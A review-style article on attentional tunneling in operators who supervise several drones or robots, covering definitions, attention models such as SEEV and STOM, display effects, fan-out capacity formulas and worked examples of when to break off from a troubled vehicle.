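# Attentional tunneling in multi-vehicle supervision: how operators fixate on one troubled vehicle and what has been tried against it

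## One operator, several vehicles, and what counts as tunneling

Attentional tunneling is keeping attention on one task or display for too long, given the importance of what is being neglected. Some authors call it cognitive tunneling or task fixation. Much of the research concerns airline pilots, but the problem also arises when one person supervises several drones or ground robots. The operator can become absorbed in one troubled vehicle while the others continue unwatched.

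Most of the evidence on that situation comes from simulator experiments run between 2002 and 2014. Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, gave the practical motive for the early work. The US Army used two pilots for each remotely piloted aircraft, was short of pilots, and wanted one pilot to handle two or more aircraft.

### The operator's job

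An operator at a desk might supervise three drones searching a river valley for a missing hiker. The screen shows a map of the drones and their planned routes, a camera picture from each drone, and gauges for battery, engine and radio link. The drones fly themselves between points the operator has set. Most of the time the operator looks from one drone to the next. Occasionally the operator has to give a drone a new route, send it for a closer pass, or decide whether an orange patch is a tent.

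Engineers call this work supervisory control. Automation runs the machines, and a person monitors them and occasionally steps in. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it as a cycle in which the person plans, passes the plan to the computer, monitors, intervenes, and learns from what happened. The paper gives the example of air traffic control, where one controller can oversee many aircraft because the pilots do the flying and no single aircraft needs the controller's constant attention.

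Monitoring several aircraft can be slow and dull. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced military operators supervise five simulated aircraft with what was then the standard method. For each aircraft, the operator read 13 health values off a form and compared them with a paper checklist, on which the acceptable range varied with the stage of flight, then checked two position values against the planned route on a map. The screen showed only one aircraft's form at a time, and checking each aircraft took about five minutes. The researchers distinguish supervising from controlling, which means running the mission and the camera. They concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only about three.

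Three measures of time recur in the research. In the search for the hiker, suppose drone A stops in front of a power line and hovers until someone draws it a new route, which takes a minute. That minute is the interaction time, the time an operator must attend to a vehicle to bring it back to acceptable performance. Meanwhile drone B has four minutes of planned route left, after which it will circle and waste its battery. Those four minutes are its neglect time, which *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) defines as how long a vehicle should keep performing acceptably with nobody attending to it. Elsewhere "neglect time" can simply mean how long a vehicle actually goes without attention. If the operator gets back to B after six minutes, B has been circling for two. Those two minutes are wait time, the time a vehicle that needs help goes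 without it.

Mitchell and colleagues sort wait time by its cause. A drone may wait its turn while the operator is busy with another. It may keep waiting while the operator, now looking at it, works out what to do. Or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. All three kinds of waiting reduce fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one operator can handle. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that their fan-out predictions fell by up to 67% once they included wait time.

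Situation awareness is knowing the state of the vehicles and their surroundings, and what is likely to happen next. It is usually described as having three levels. In the example, the operator sees that B's icon is near the end of its line, understands that B has no further route, and predicts that B will start to circle in a minute. The paper *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* counts maintaining this knowledge as part of the crew's mental workload, since it takes attention and inference.

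*Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) points out that any time spent on robot A is time spent neglecting robot B, so some neglect is built into the job. A definition of tunneling therefore has to cover only the neglect that should not have happened.

### Two definitions

Wickens and Dixon start from theories of how people do two things at once. People can sometimes do this, as when a driver talks while steering, but when the workload is heavy enough they may handle only one task at a time, which psychologists call single-channel behavior. Tunneling is a form of single-channel behavior that researchers often observe under high workload. In the 2002 definition, the operator attends to only one task and leaves the others unattended for a "non-optimally long period of time", because the operator does not switch back to them as often as their priority or importance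 calls for.

The first part alone describes ordinary behavior, and only the second part makes that description a criticism. Drawing a route around a power line may take a person's whole attention for a minute, and nobody would call that a failure.

Three years later, Wickens (2005) broadened the definition in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016) quote the new version in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*, a NASA memorandum. Tunneling now means keeping attention on a channel of information, a diagnostic hypothesis or a task goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected loss from missing events on other channels, ignoring other hypotheses or leaving other tasks undone.

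Because the 2005 definition includes hypotheses, it can cover an operator who monitors every vehicle properly but is stuck on one explanation. For example, drone A's picture might keep freezing because its battery is failing, while the operator is sure that hills are blocking the radio signal. The operator may still be glancing at all three drones as they should, yet count as tunneled under this definition. The 2002 definition, which is about tasks, would not clearly cover this case.

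The earlier definition also emphasizes how often the operator returns to the neglected tasks, while the later one emphasizes how long attention stays in one place. An operator who switches between A and C every twenty seconds and never visits B neglects B without staying anywhere for long. That is bad scheduling, and calling it tunneling would stretch either definition. Researchers can distinguish such cases by tracking eye movements. In *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues (2021) gave people four subtasks that needed different amounts of visual attention, and recorded the total time spent on each, how often people sampled it, and how long each look lasted.

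Experimenters usually measure something cruder than tunneling itself. Lewis (2025), in the dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects*, notes that the two most common behavioral measures, missed rare events and worse performance on the other tasks, both capture the neglect. But people miss events and neglect tasks for many reasons besides tunneling.

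### What tunneling is confused with

Overload is the condition most similar to tunneling. An overloaded operator has more work than anyone could do in the time, however well they organized it. For example, if all three drones stop within the same few seconds and each needs a minute of route-drawing, the last one waits two minutes whatever the operator does.

The delays in the paper-checklist study look like inattention but probably had another cause. Operators took three minutes on average to detect that an aircraft had strayed from its route. But at five minutes per aircraft, a full round of five aircraft would take 25 minutes, so a slow response is weak evidence that anyone was stuck on one of them. Porat and colleagues then put all five forms on the screen at once and marked each value as intact, warning or fault. The same operators now spotted most faults in about five seconds, though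 route deviations, which the new markings did not address, took as long as before. One way to distinguish tunneling from a workload or display problem is to ask whether visiting the aircraft in a different order would have shortened the delays. If not, the workload or the display is at fault. In a real control room, tunneling may occur alongside these problems, since Wickens and Dixon expect it to appear under heavy workload.

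Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count passes in a basketball game and many do not see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Similarly, a drone operator counting cars in vehicle A's camera picture might not see a hiker's tent in the middle of it. This can happen within seconds and without the operator neglecting any other vehicle. Nor does it require too much attention to the task, since the basketball viewers were doing what the experimenters had asked. Begault and colleagues treat inattentional blindness and tunneling as related, which makes sense because an operator who has tunneled on A can easily miss a warning light on B. They also describe inattentional deafness, in which a demanding visual task makes people miss sounds, so an absorbed operator may not notice an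 audible alarm.

Change blindness is a failure to notice that something is different from before. The operator looks at the map, then at a camera picture, then at the map again, and does not see that B's icon has shifted off its route line. The operator did return to B, perhaps at the right moment, so more frequent checks might not have helped. Slow changes are also hard to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe a robot with a slightly miscalibrated direction sensor, whose position error grows so gradually that the operator may not realize it needs help.

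Lapses from boredom occur when workload is low. After forty quiet minutes, the operator is thinking about dinner when C's battery warning lights up. The operator has stopped paying attention to all the vehicles, rather than fixating on one. According to Mitchell and colleagues, situation awareness can fall under high workload, because tasks compete for attention, and under low workload, through boredom and complacency. A missed warning alone does not show which of these happened.

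Tunneling and complacency are not entirely separate. Wickens lists complacency brought on by automation among the conditions that create tunneling. For example, an operator might trust B's autopilot so completely that all their attention goes to A. That operator is busy, and has tunneled partly because checking B seemed pointless. The daydreamer, however, has not tunneled on anything in the search.

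### Why a long look is not enough

The phrases "non-optimally long" and "longer than optimal" in the two definitions both compare what the operator did with what the operator should have done. A recording of where the operator looked does not show what the operator should have done.

An operator who spends three minutes on drone A at the power line without looking elsewhere is working reasonably if B and C each have ten minutes of safe flight ahead and the operator knows it. The same three minutes are a dangerous mistake if B has only one minute of route left, with an airport's approach path beyond it. An eye tracker would record identical data in both cases.

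A standard for when to switch vehicles needs information that an eye tracker doesn't record. *Executive Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes one candidate, a model by the researcher Michael Freed that bases the decision to switch on four considerations. The first is urgency, which is how long the operator can wait before it is too late to finish the task. If B has four minutes of route left and needs one minute of work, the operator can stay with A for three more minutes. The second is importance, or how serious the consequences are if the task is left undone. They are minor if B merely circles and extremely serious if it strays among airliners. The third is how long the new task will occupy the operator, and the fourth is the extra work caused by switching, such as having to work out again where a half-drawn route was meant to go. According to the chapter,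 nobody seems to have fully tested how closely people follow the model's prescriptions. The model describes what good switching would look like, and real operators often have to guess at the quantities in it.

That guessing affects how one should judge them. The 2005 definition uses the *expected* cost of neglect, which depends on what might go wrong and how likely it is. If B's engine fails without warning in the second minute, while the operator is sensibly dealing with A, the choice to stay with A was still sound given what the operator could have known. But an operator who stares at A for ten minutes without checking B and C may have tunneled even if both return safely.

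No single number of seconds marks the boundary for all vehicles, either. In the experiments of Goodrich and colleagues, each student managed two simulated robots at several levels of autonomy. A joystick-controlled robot stopped as soon as the student let go, so its performance dropped to zero after about half a second of neglect. A robot following a list of waypoints could keep going much longer. Five seconds of neglect might therefore be trivial for the waypoint robot but far too long for the joystick robot, although a robot that merely stops may only delay the team.

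Experiments do not always set the standard that their own definition of tunneling requires. Wickens and Dixon had pilots fly one simulated aircraft, find and inspect targets through a camera, and watch four gauges for failures. If a failure came while a pilot was dealing with one kind of target, the pilot was free to decide which mattered more. In one condition a sound announced the failures, but it did not reliably help pilots who were busy inspecting a target. The researchers suggested a "total cognitive lockout", and added that a pilot might be unaware of the alarm or might be choosing to leave it. Because the instructions let pilots set their own priorities, choosing to leave the alarm is hard to call a mistake.

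The same problem is more serious in the NASA memorandum. To induce tunneling, Begault and colleagues had people memorize sequences of numbers or colors while listening for a call sign, and gave encouraging feedback only for the memory task. They defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. This is a workable measure of neglect, but participants who ignored call signs may have been rationally giving their attention to the only task that was rewarded.

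Even a complete log of an operator's actions leaves gaps of this kind. Crandall and colleagues measured the time between when an operator finished work on one vehicle and started on the next. This interval includes both the time spent getting oriented and choosing a vehicle and the time spent deliberately watching all of them. The researchers did not try to separate the two because they would have needed to know what the operator intended.

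## What holds attention on one vehicle

Psychologists who study pilots have built two models that may help explain why an operator keeps looking at drone A, whether or not that is a mistake. One describes where people look, and the other describes which task they choose to work on. Both come from research in cockpits and laboratories, so applying them to a fleet takes some guesswork.

### Where the eyes go

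The model of looking is called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. In the version that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe, the four ingredients add up, each with its own weight:

attractiveness of an area = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The lowercase letters are the weights. S is salience, which depends mostly on how strongly the area contrasts with its background. EF is the effort of moving attention to the area, which grows with its distance from where the person is looking. It is subtracted because effort discourages people from looking. EX is expectancy, or how much the person expects something new to appear there. It is high for a gauge that changes constantly. V is value, which is the area's relevance to a task multiplied by that task's priority.

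A computer version of the model moves a simulated eye around the display. About three times a second, the eye either stays where it is or moves, with odds proportional to the attractiveness of each area (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015, *Discrete task switching in overload*).

Suppose an operator supervises four drones. The operator is looking at drone A's live camera picture, which fills the middle of the screen. Beside it are three quiet status panels for B, C and D. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1.

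| Area | S | EF | EX | V | Total | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's camera picture | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 61% |
| B's panel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |
| C's panel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |
| D's panel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

The camera picture gets more than four times as many looks as any panel, even though all four areas have the same value. Some of that difference is reasonable, because more happens in a moving picture. Only expectancy and value bear on where the operator ought to look. With just those two terms, the camera's share falls to 42% and each panel's rises to 19%. In this example, the other 19 percentage points come only from salience and effort, because the camera picture is bright and the operator's eyes are already on it.

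If D comes within a minute of the end of its route, the value of its panel rises to 1 while the panel's appearance stays the same. The panel's share rises to 21%, but the camera still gets 55%. Even that increase depends on the operator knowing how little route D has left.

According to the 2009 paper, SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time among areas of the cockpit, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. But it explains uneven scanning better than it explains ignoring a panel completely. With the values in the table, the simulated eye would still visit each panel every two or three seconds, so some further explanation is needed for an operator who ignores B for three minutes.

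### Which task gets done

An operator can also glance at B's panel while still thinking about A's power line. The Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model addresses this problem by predicting whether a person will stay with the ongoing task or switch, and to which waiting task. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria built it for overloaded people whose tasks are too demanding to do at the same time.

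In STOM, a waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, or high in priority, or if a salient cue, such as a sound or a light, reminds the person of it. Interest and priority also make the ongoing task harder to leave. Salience doesn't count for the ongoing task, since a person already doing a task needs no reminder to start it.

The ongoing task also has an advantage over others because switching takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid, particularly when they are already working hard. A meta-analysis of 31 experiments by Wickens and colleagues included 25 estimates, from 15 studies, of how often people switch when they have a choice. On average, people stayed with the current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). All 25 estimates showed a preference for staying, although participants in many of the experiments were told to do two tasks equally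 often and in random order. In the two estimates from bilingual speakers choosing between languages, fluent bilinguals switched 35% of the time and people with weaker Spanish 24%, which fits the idea that people switch less when the work is harder for them.

The other well-supported estimate is that people chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time, plus or minus five points, across 11 experiments. The evidence on the remaining features was thin. Only three studies tested priority, and its effect on which task people chose looked small. In one of them, a flight simulation, priority affected how long pilots stayed on a task after switching to it, but not necessarily whether they switched. Only one study tested interest, and it found that interest influenced people's choice between search databases more than ease did. On salience, the researchers concluded that a sound is about 12% more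 effective than a visual signal at interrupting people, measured by how quickly they switched. When later experiments in the same laboratory set the features against each other, participants favored a salient, easy task over a more interesting one that they rated higher in priority.

That last result is discouraging for anyone supervising a fleet. If drone B has a serious problem but its panel shows only a small change in a number, little besides B's priority would draw the operator's attention to it.

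A 60% chance of staying cannot by itself explain why an operator would remain on A for minutes. In STOM, an operator repeatedly chooses whether to stay or switch, and the researchers suggest about 0.7 seconds as a reasonable time step, because that was the shortest time pilots spent on any task in one busy simulation. With a 60% chance of staying at each step, a person stays on a task for less than two seconds on average. An average stay of 70 seconds would require a 99% chance. The features of A's problem, rather than a general reluctance to switch, would therefore have to account for most of a stay lasting minutes. The experiments behind the 60% figure also mostly involved choices made within about a second, and many of them did not overload anyone. Wickens and colleagues suggest that under heavy mental load people may sometimes switch less and less until they are tunneling, but the meta-analysis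 did not measure that.

A task's difficulty may help hold an operator's attention. The 2015 model gave the difficulty of the ongoing task no effect because the researchers had found too few studies to estimate one. The 2016 version, described in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016), predicts that people are less likely to leave a difficult task once they have begun it. If so, an operator might put off dealing with a drone's puzzling fault because it looks hard, then find it hard to leave once they start. Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017) wrote in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)* that newer work supported the model as a predictive tool but was also turning up uncertainties.

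### Compelling displays

In a 2005 review, Wickens named four conditions that create tunneling: the location of a head-up display, compelling 3D displays, fault management, and complacency induced by automation. The two display conditions have been studied most.

*Display Compellingness*, Wickens and Yeh's 2018 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes compellingness as a property of a display that attracts attention at the expense of other tasks and displays. The features they suspect include realism, motion, color, a 3D view from inside the scene, and head-up location. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens point out the risk of circular reasoning. If "compelling" just means "hard to interrupt", it cannot explain why people are hard to interrupt. Their solution is to identify the compelling features in advance and then test whether people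 respond less to other things.

A head-up display shows flight data on a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view, so the pilot can read it without looking down. Concern about these displays dates to a 1980 simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price, in which pilots landing with a head-up display were more likely to miss a runway incursion (something on the runway that should not be there) than pilots landing without one. The study reported no statistical test of the difference. A later meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Wickens and Yeh summarize, found that head-up displays helped performance overall. The disadvantage was small, appeared only during landing, and was statistically reliable only for unexpected events.

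The 2009 paper by Wickens and colleagues complicates this. They pooled miss rates from 25 sets of simulator data and found that pilots missed 36% of events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without. But when they divided the events by how surprising they were, the display reliably increased misses only for later events, which pilots had more reason to expect (40% against 28%). For the first abnormal event of an experiment, the most surprising kind, pilots with the display missed fewer (37% against 48%), although that difference could be chance. The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair, since several of the studies without a head-up display used another attention-grabbing display instead. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the pull of head-up displays on attention is not a major concern and that their advantages far outweigh their drawbacks.

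For a fleet operator at a desk, the nearest equivalent to a head-up display is a camera picture with battery and altitude figures overlaid on it. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested the hypothesis that people can focus on the display or the world behind it, but not both at once. If the same holds for camera overlays, an operator reading drone A's altitude could miss something in drone A's own picture, but that would be inattentional blindness rather than neglect of drone B.

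The evidence on 3D displays is stronger and closer to the subject. Some cockpits have a synthetic vision display, a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead. Designers can add a "tunnel" or "highway in the sky", a series of boxes for the pilot to fly through, which helps pilots follow the route much more accurately. In seven simulator studies that Wickens and Yeh describe, occasional hazards such as a blimp were visible outside the window but not on any navigation display. Pilots flying with the synthetic view and tunnel missed 52% of them, against 28% with conventional instruments. Eye tracking in one of the studies showed that pilots spent a larger proportion of their time looking at the tunnel display, which may explain the difference. The pooled data from 2009 gave a similar result for highly surprising events outside, 55% against 33%. This is not full confirmation, because the two analyses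 come from the same research community and may share experiments.

Iani and Wickens (2007) found the opposite. They put 40 instrument-rated pilots, who averaged 22 years of age and 430 hours of flying, in a simulator with a synthetic vision display. Half had the tunnel, and the other half got the same guidance as written heading and altitude commands. Each pilot flew three curved eight-minute approaches. Four minutes into the third, a storm on the navigation map changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilot had to choose between a short route that the storm might affect and a longer detour. An air traffic controller also gave a spoken warning to half the pilots in each group. The storm was dangerous for some pilots and harmless for others.

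Of the pilots using the tunnel, 60% reported noticing the change in the storm, compared with 20% of the pilots without it. When there was no spoken warning, the figures were 40% and zero. If the tunnel caused tunneling, the pilots using it should have noticed the change less often. They also flew more precisely, straying 15 meters from the path on average, compared with 203 meters for the other pilots. When the storm was dangerous, the tunnel pilots' flying got worse in the ten seconds after the storm turned, which suggests they took some attention off the tunnel to deal with it.

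Each combination of conditions had only five pilots, and the researchers learned who had noticed the storm by asking afterwards. Still, the difference between 60% and 20% is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vivid display simply traps people's attention. Iani and Wickens offer several explanations. The tunnel made flying easier, which left pilots with attention to spare. Watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, whereas the hazards in the earlier studies were complete surprises. The storm also appeared inside the cockpit, on a map in the corner of the same display, while the blimps were outside.

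Like the tunnel display, a live video feed is realistic, moves, and puts the viewer inside the scene. But the tunnel also showed pilots exactly where to fly. Video from a drone facing a power line gives the operator a problem to interpret, so there is less reason to expect it to free up attention for anything else. Realism can also change what people believe. In a study outside aviation that Wickens and Yeh cite, people who saw more realistic simulated terrain relied more on automated cues about dangers in it, even when the cues were not entirely reliable.

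Looking at a display more does not always harm performance. Another study in the same review compared electronic taxi maps with and without a moving symbol for the aircraft. With the symbol, captains looked at the map substantially more and out of the window less, but they taxied no worse and responded just as well when the symbol unexpectedly failed. The map may have held their attention because it was useful.

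### Faults and trusted automation

Fault management is the cause of tunneling that best fits a troubled drone. The classic example is the 1972 crash of an airliner in the Everglades, which killed 99 people. Iani and Wickens (2004), in a technical report on their experiment, describe a crew so absorbed in diagnosing a faulty landing gear indicator that nobody noticed the aircraft slowly descending. The diagnosis held the crew's attention without any compelling display. Wickens and colleagues also cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators diagnosing a fault did not notice a critical indicator.

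Accidents show that this can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often. The 2009 paper predicted miss rates with an extended version of SEEV, which adds an unexpected event to the scene and counts it as missed if the simulated eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds. It predicted that a pilot monitoring a traffic display would miss a very surprising event outside the window 52% of the time, and 83% of the time when also handling an engine failure. The 83% figure depends heavily on an assumption, because the modelers represented the mental demands of the failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view, which is the effect one would want to test. The model had matched observed miss rates to within 14 percentage points in six other conditions, but none of those tested fault management.

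Complacency can also keep attention on A. An operator who trusts B's autopilot sees no point in checking B. In SEEV terms, expectancy for B's panel drops towards zero, while A becomes no more attractive. In the pooled flight data, pilots missed 50% of first, completely unexpected events outside the window, but only 23% of later ones, once they knew such events were possible. They missed 41% of events on the cockpit instruments whether or not they were forewarned. The researchers found this surprising and had no firm explanation for it.

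More capable automation may make the problem worse. In a presentation that NASA hosts, Wickens's "lumberjack" analogy compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it stands. Automation that does more helps more while it works but causes greater problems when it fails. For a fleet, this would mean that operators are least prepared for the rare failures of their most reliable drones. The two causes can easily combine when a fault on A holds the operator's attention and the three other drones, which the operator trusts, seem to need nothing.

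### From one aircraft to several

A cockpit's altimeter, map and tunnel display all show the same flight, so reading one helps the pilot understand the others. A fleet operator who looks at drone B learns nothing about drone A, and also has to remember where B was going and what it was supposed to do. Switching vehicles therefore probably takes more effort than switching instruments. If so, cockpit studies would underestimate how reluctant fleet operators are to switch.

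Other differences suggest the opposite. In the tunnel studies, pilots most often missed hazards that they had no reason to expect and that appeared on no navigation display. A drone operator expects trouble, and it usually shows up somewhere on the screen. Such trouble is more like the storm in Iani and Wickens's experiment, which the tunnel pilots noticed more often. So it would be a mistake to apply the 52% figure to drones.

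Pilots also learn a fixed order of priorities: fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate, then manage the systems. A crew that works on an indicator light while losing altitude has clearly got the order wrong. The drones in a fleet have no fixed order, because whichever one is about to hit something comes first, and which one that is can change from minute to minute. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) moved on to two drones in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. With two drones, researchers can directly measure how much an operator neglects one while attending to the other.

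### What draws people from one robot to another

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool that records where people look while they watch two robots, then replays some of their gaze shifts and prompts them to explain why they left one view and why they moved to the other. A language model groups the answers into patterns, which the person can correct. The tool works from recordings, unlike systems that use gaze to detect fixation as it happens. The researchers want designers to use the resulting "attention profile" to adjust how robots behave, but they have not yet tried this.

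Twelve people with no background in the work each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, working in a living room, or searching a hallway for a missing person. Each robot had three camera views, so the screen showed six pictures. To measure what drew people from one robot to the other, the researchers divided each activity's share of the gaze shifts towards a robot by the share of time the robot spent on that activity. A score above 1 means the activity attracted more looks than its duration would predict. Fine movements of the robot's gripper and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

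The participants differed a good deal in what attracted their looks. Across all 12 people, agreement on actions was only 0.24 on Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Within each group of four who watched the same type of scene, it was between 0.54 and 0.70. For simple movements, overall agreement was 0.14, which was not statistically significant at the usual level, and group agreement ranged from 0.18 for the living room to 0.57 for the hallway. The study can't establish that operators have their own attention styles, because every participant saw a different pairing of clips and had to talk to the robots while watching. Some talked continuously, and others only when they saw something worth a warning.

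Participants' own explanations may also be unreliable. When they ranked what had drawn their gaze, six of the 12 put the robot's behavior first, four chose visual features, and two chose the task. But several were unsure whether they were remembering their reasons or making them up, and one worried that the replay "makes me fake remember".

One participant described getting bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have discovered a new object. This suggests that a troubled vehicle doesn't always hold attention. A drone hovering motionless in front of a power line is in trouble but looks idle on camera, and idle robots attracted fewer looks than expected. Trouble may hold operators' attention mainly after they have noticed it and started trying to fix it. Zhou and colleagues could not test this because their participants could only watch the robots. The study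 also did not define where participants should have been looking, so it cannot show whether anyone watched one robot for too long.

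## When staying with one vehicle becomes too long

An operator spends too long on one drone when the other drones lose more from the wait than that drone gains. To measure that loss, researchers need to know how long each drone can operate without the operator's attention. They first worked this out to determine how many robots one person can run.

### Capacity with and without waiting

The original formula dates from 2003. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the fraction of an operator's time that one robot takes up, and defined fan-out (FO) as one divided by that fraction. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, this gives:

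FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for four minutes on its own and then needs one minute of attention. While it flies, the operator has time to serve four other drones, so fan-out is five. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain that the ratio of these two times is the number of other robots, and the "plus one" in the formula is the original robot. They extended the idea to mixed fleets, where each robot's neglect time (how long it can be left alone) must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others.

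Neglect time also depends on how much decline the operator will accept. In a simulation with 40 students, Crandall and colleagues estimated that a robot following a list of waypoints would still be working at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. That is acceptable if the minimum is 30%, but if the minimum is 50%, the operator needed to return sooner.

The formula assumes an operator who reaches every robot just as its neglect time runs out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, allowed for an operator who keeps vehicles waiting. They use the same three causes of waiting as Mitchell and colleagues: working out what to do (interaction wait), being busy with another vehicle (queue wait), and lost situation awareness. Interaction wait is already part of IT, so they added only the other two, as WT:

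FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the drones in the example wait an average of one minute for attention, fan-out falls from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on attack missions. There were two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and the other with 13. Each person used one of four scheduling displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated was a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

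Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds, and waits from lost situation awareness 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Capacity estimates fell by up to 67% in the harder session. With the most automated display, the drop was 36%. Only three people used each display, so these percentages are rough.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked such estimates against how well people performed. Twelve participants sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze and had eight minutes to collect objects and get every robot out. They did best with four to six robots. The original formula's estimates rose almost in step with the size of the team the data came from, so it is of little use for choosing a team size. The version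 with wait times gave fairly steady estimates, but they were too low.

Some researchers have recently asked people to estimate their own capacity instead. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people supervising several AI coding agents, participants expected to supervise 1.44 more agents comfortably with the new tool. Most had little experience with this kind of work. People may feel comfortable while neglecting one agent, so the figure doesn't show whether they tunnel.

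### What tunneling does to the estimate

Suppose an operator finishes drone A's new route in one minute, then spends two more minutes perfecting it. A's recorded interaction time triples, just as it might if the route had been difficult to plan. Meanwhile, drone B reaches the end of its route and starts to wait. This delay is queue wait if the operator knows about B and puts it off, or wait from lost situation awareness if the operator hasn't noticed B. Tunneling can therefore increase interaction time and both kinds of wait, but so can slow software or too much work.

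Tunneling should not change neglect time, which depends on the drone and its surroundings. But if an experimenter measures neglect time as the time a drone actually spends unattended, tunneling will make the operator's capacity look larger. If the operator ignores B for ten minutes instead of four, the original formula gives a fan-out of 11 instead of five.

The large share of waiting that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost awareness does not measure tunneling, because they counted a wait as lost awareness only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time. They counted it as queue wait only if the operator went straight to the waiting drone after finishing with another. If an operator is absorbed in drone A while drone B waits unnoticed, the operator is busy, so the delay would not count as lost awareness. If the operator then went to drone C before B, it might not count as queue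 wait either. The typical cases they describe are lapses, such as forgetting to fire on a target and leaving the drone circling.

They did find one fixation, on a planning tool. One of the four displays highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. People who used it spent so much of their spare time trying to perfect the schedule that, the researchers believed, they lost track of the drones. In this group's harder sessions, most of the queue wait came from a few large queues near the end.

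An average hides a single long wait. Suppose two operators each handle 20 requests for help. The first keeps every drone waiting 20 seconds, while the second answers 19 requests in five seconds each and leaves one drone waiting five minutes. Both have an average wait of about 20 seconds. If both also have four minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction time, they have the same fan-out of about four.

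Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring fan-out by checking at intervals how many robots are performing acceptably, then averaging the counts. This average doesn't show whether the operator neglected one robot in particular. With four robots, an average of three could mean that each was idle a quarter of the time, or that the operator abandoned one for the whole mission.

One method Crandall and Cummings tested used average times and average performance, and it predicted that teams would peak at too few robots. They suspected that using averages caused the error, so they built a simulation that used the full spread of observed behavior. Its predictions of objects collected and robots lost were reasonably good, though slightly pessimistic, and they got worse when the team size was far from the one the data came from.

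### When to break off

Whether to stay with a troubled vehicle depends on the situation at that moment. In one example, drone A is in trouble and needs 90 seconds of the operator's time, while drones B, C and D each need one 10-second service, due at 10, 40 and 70 seconds. Switching among B, C and D takes no extra time, but returning to A does, because the operator has to work out where the half-finished job stood.

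If the operator stays with A until it is finished, B is served at 90 seconds, C at 100 and D at 110, after waits of 80, 60 and 40 seconds, or 180 in all. If the operator leaves A to serve each of the other drones as it falls due, B, C and D don't wait, but A is finished later by the 30 seconds spent on them plus the time taken to resume work on A three times.

With a 5-second return time, breaking off delays A by 45 seconds but saves the other vehicles 180 seconds of waiting, four times as much. Breaking off is therefore better if a second's delay to A does less than four times as much harm as a second's wait elsewhere. With a 20-second return time, A's delay is 90 seconds and the threshold falls to two times.

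If a second's delay to A does three times as much harm as a second's delay elsewhere, the operator should break off before 90 seconds when returning to A takes 5 seconds, but stay for the full 90 when it takes 20. If A is losing height over a busy road, the operator should probably stay even when returning is quick.

An operator who breaks off three times gets nothing done on A between 10 and 100 seconds, because each return to A takes 20 seconds and the next drone is due just as the return is complete. The operator could instead leave A once, at 50 seconds, and serve the other three drones in a row.

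| Plan | Total wait for B, C and D | Delay to A, 5-second return cost | Delay to A, 20-second return cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A to the end | 180 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Break off for each drone | 0 s | 45 s | 90 s |
| Break off once, at 50 seconds | 60 s | 35 s | 50 s |

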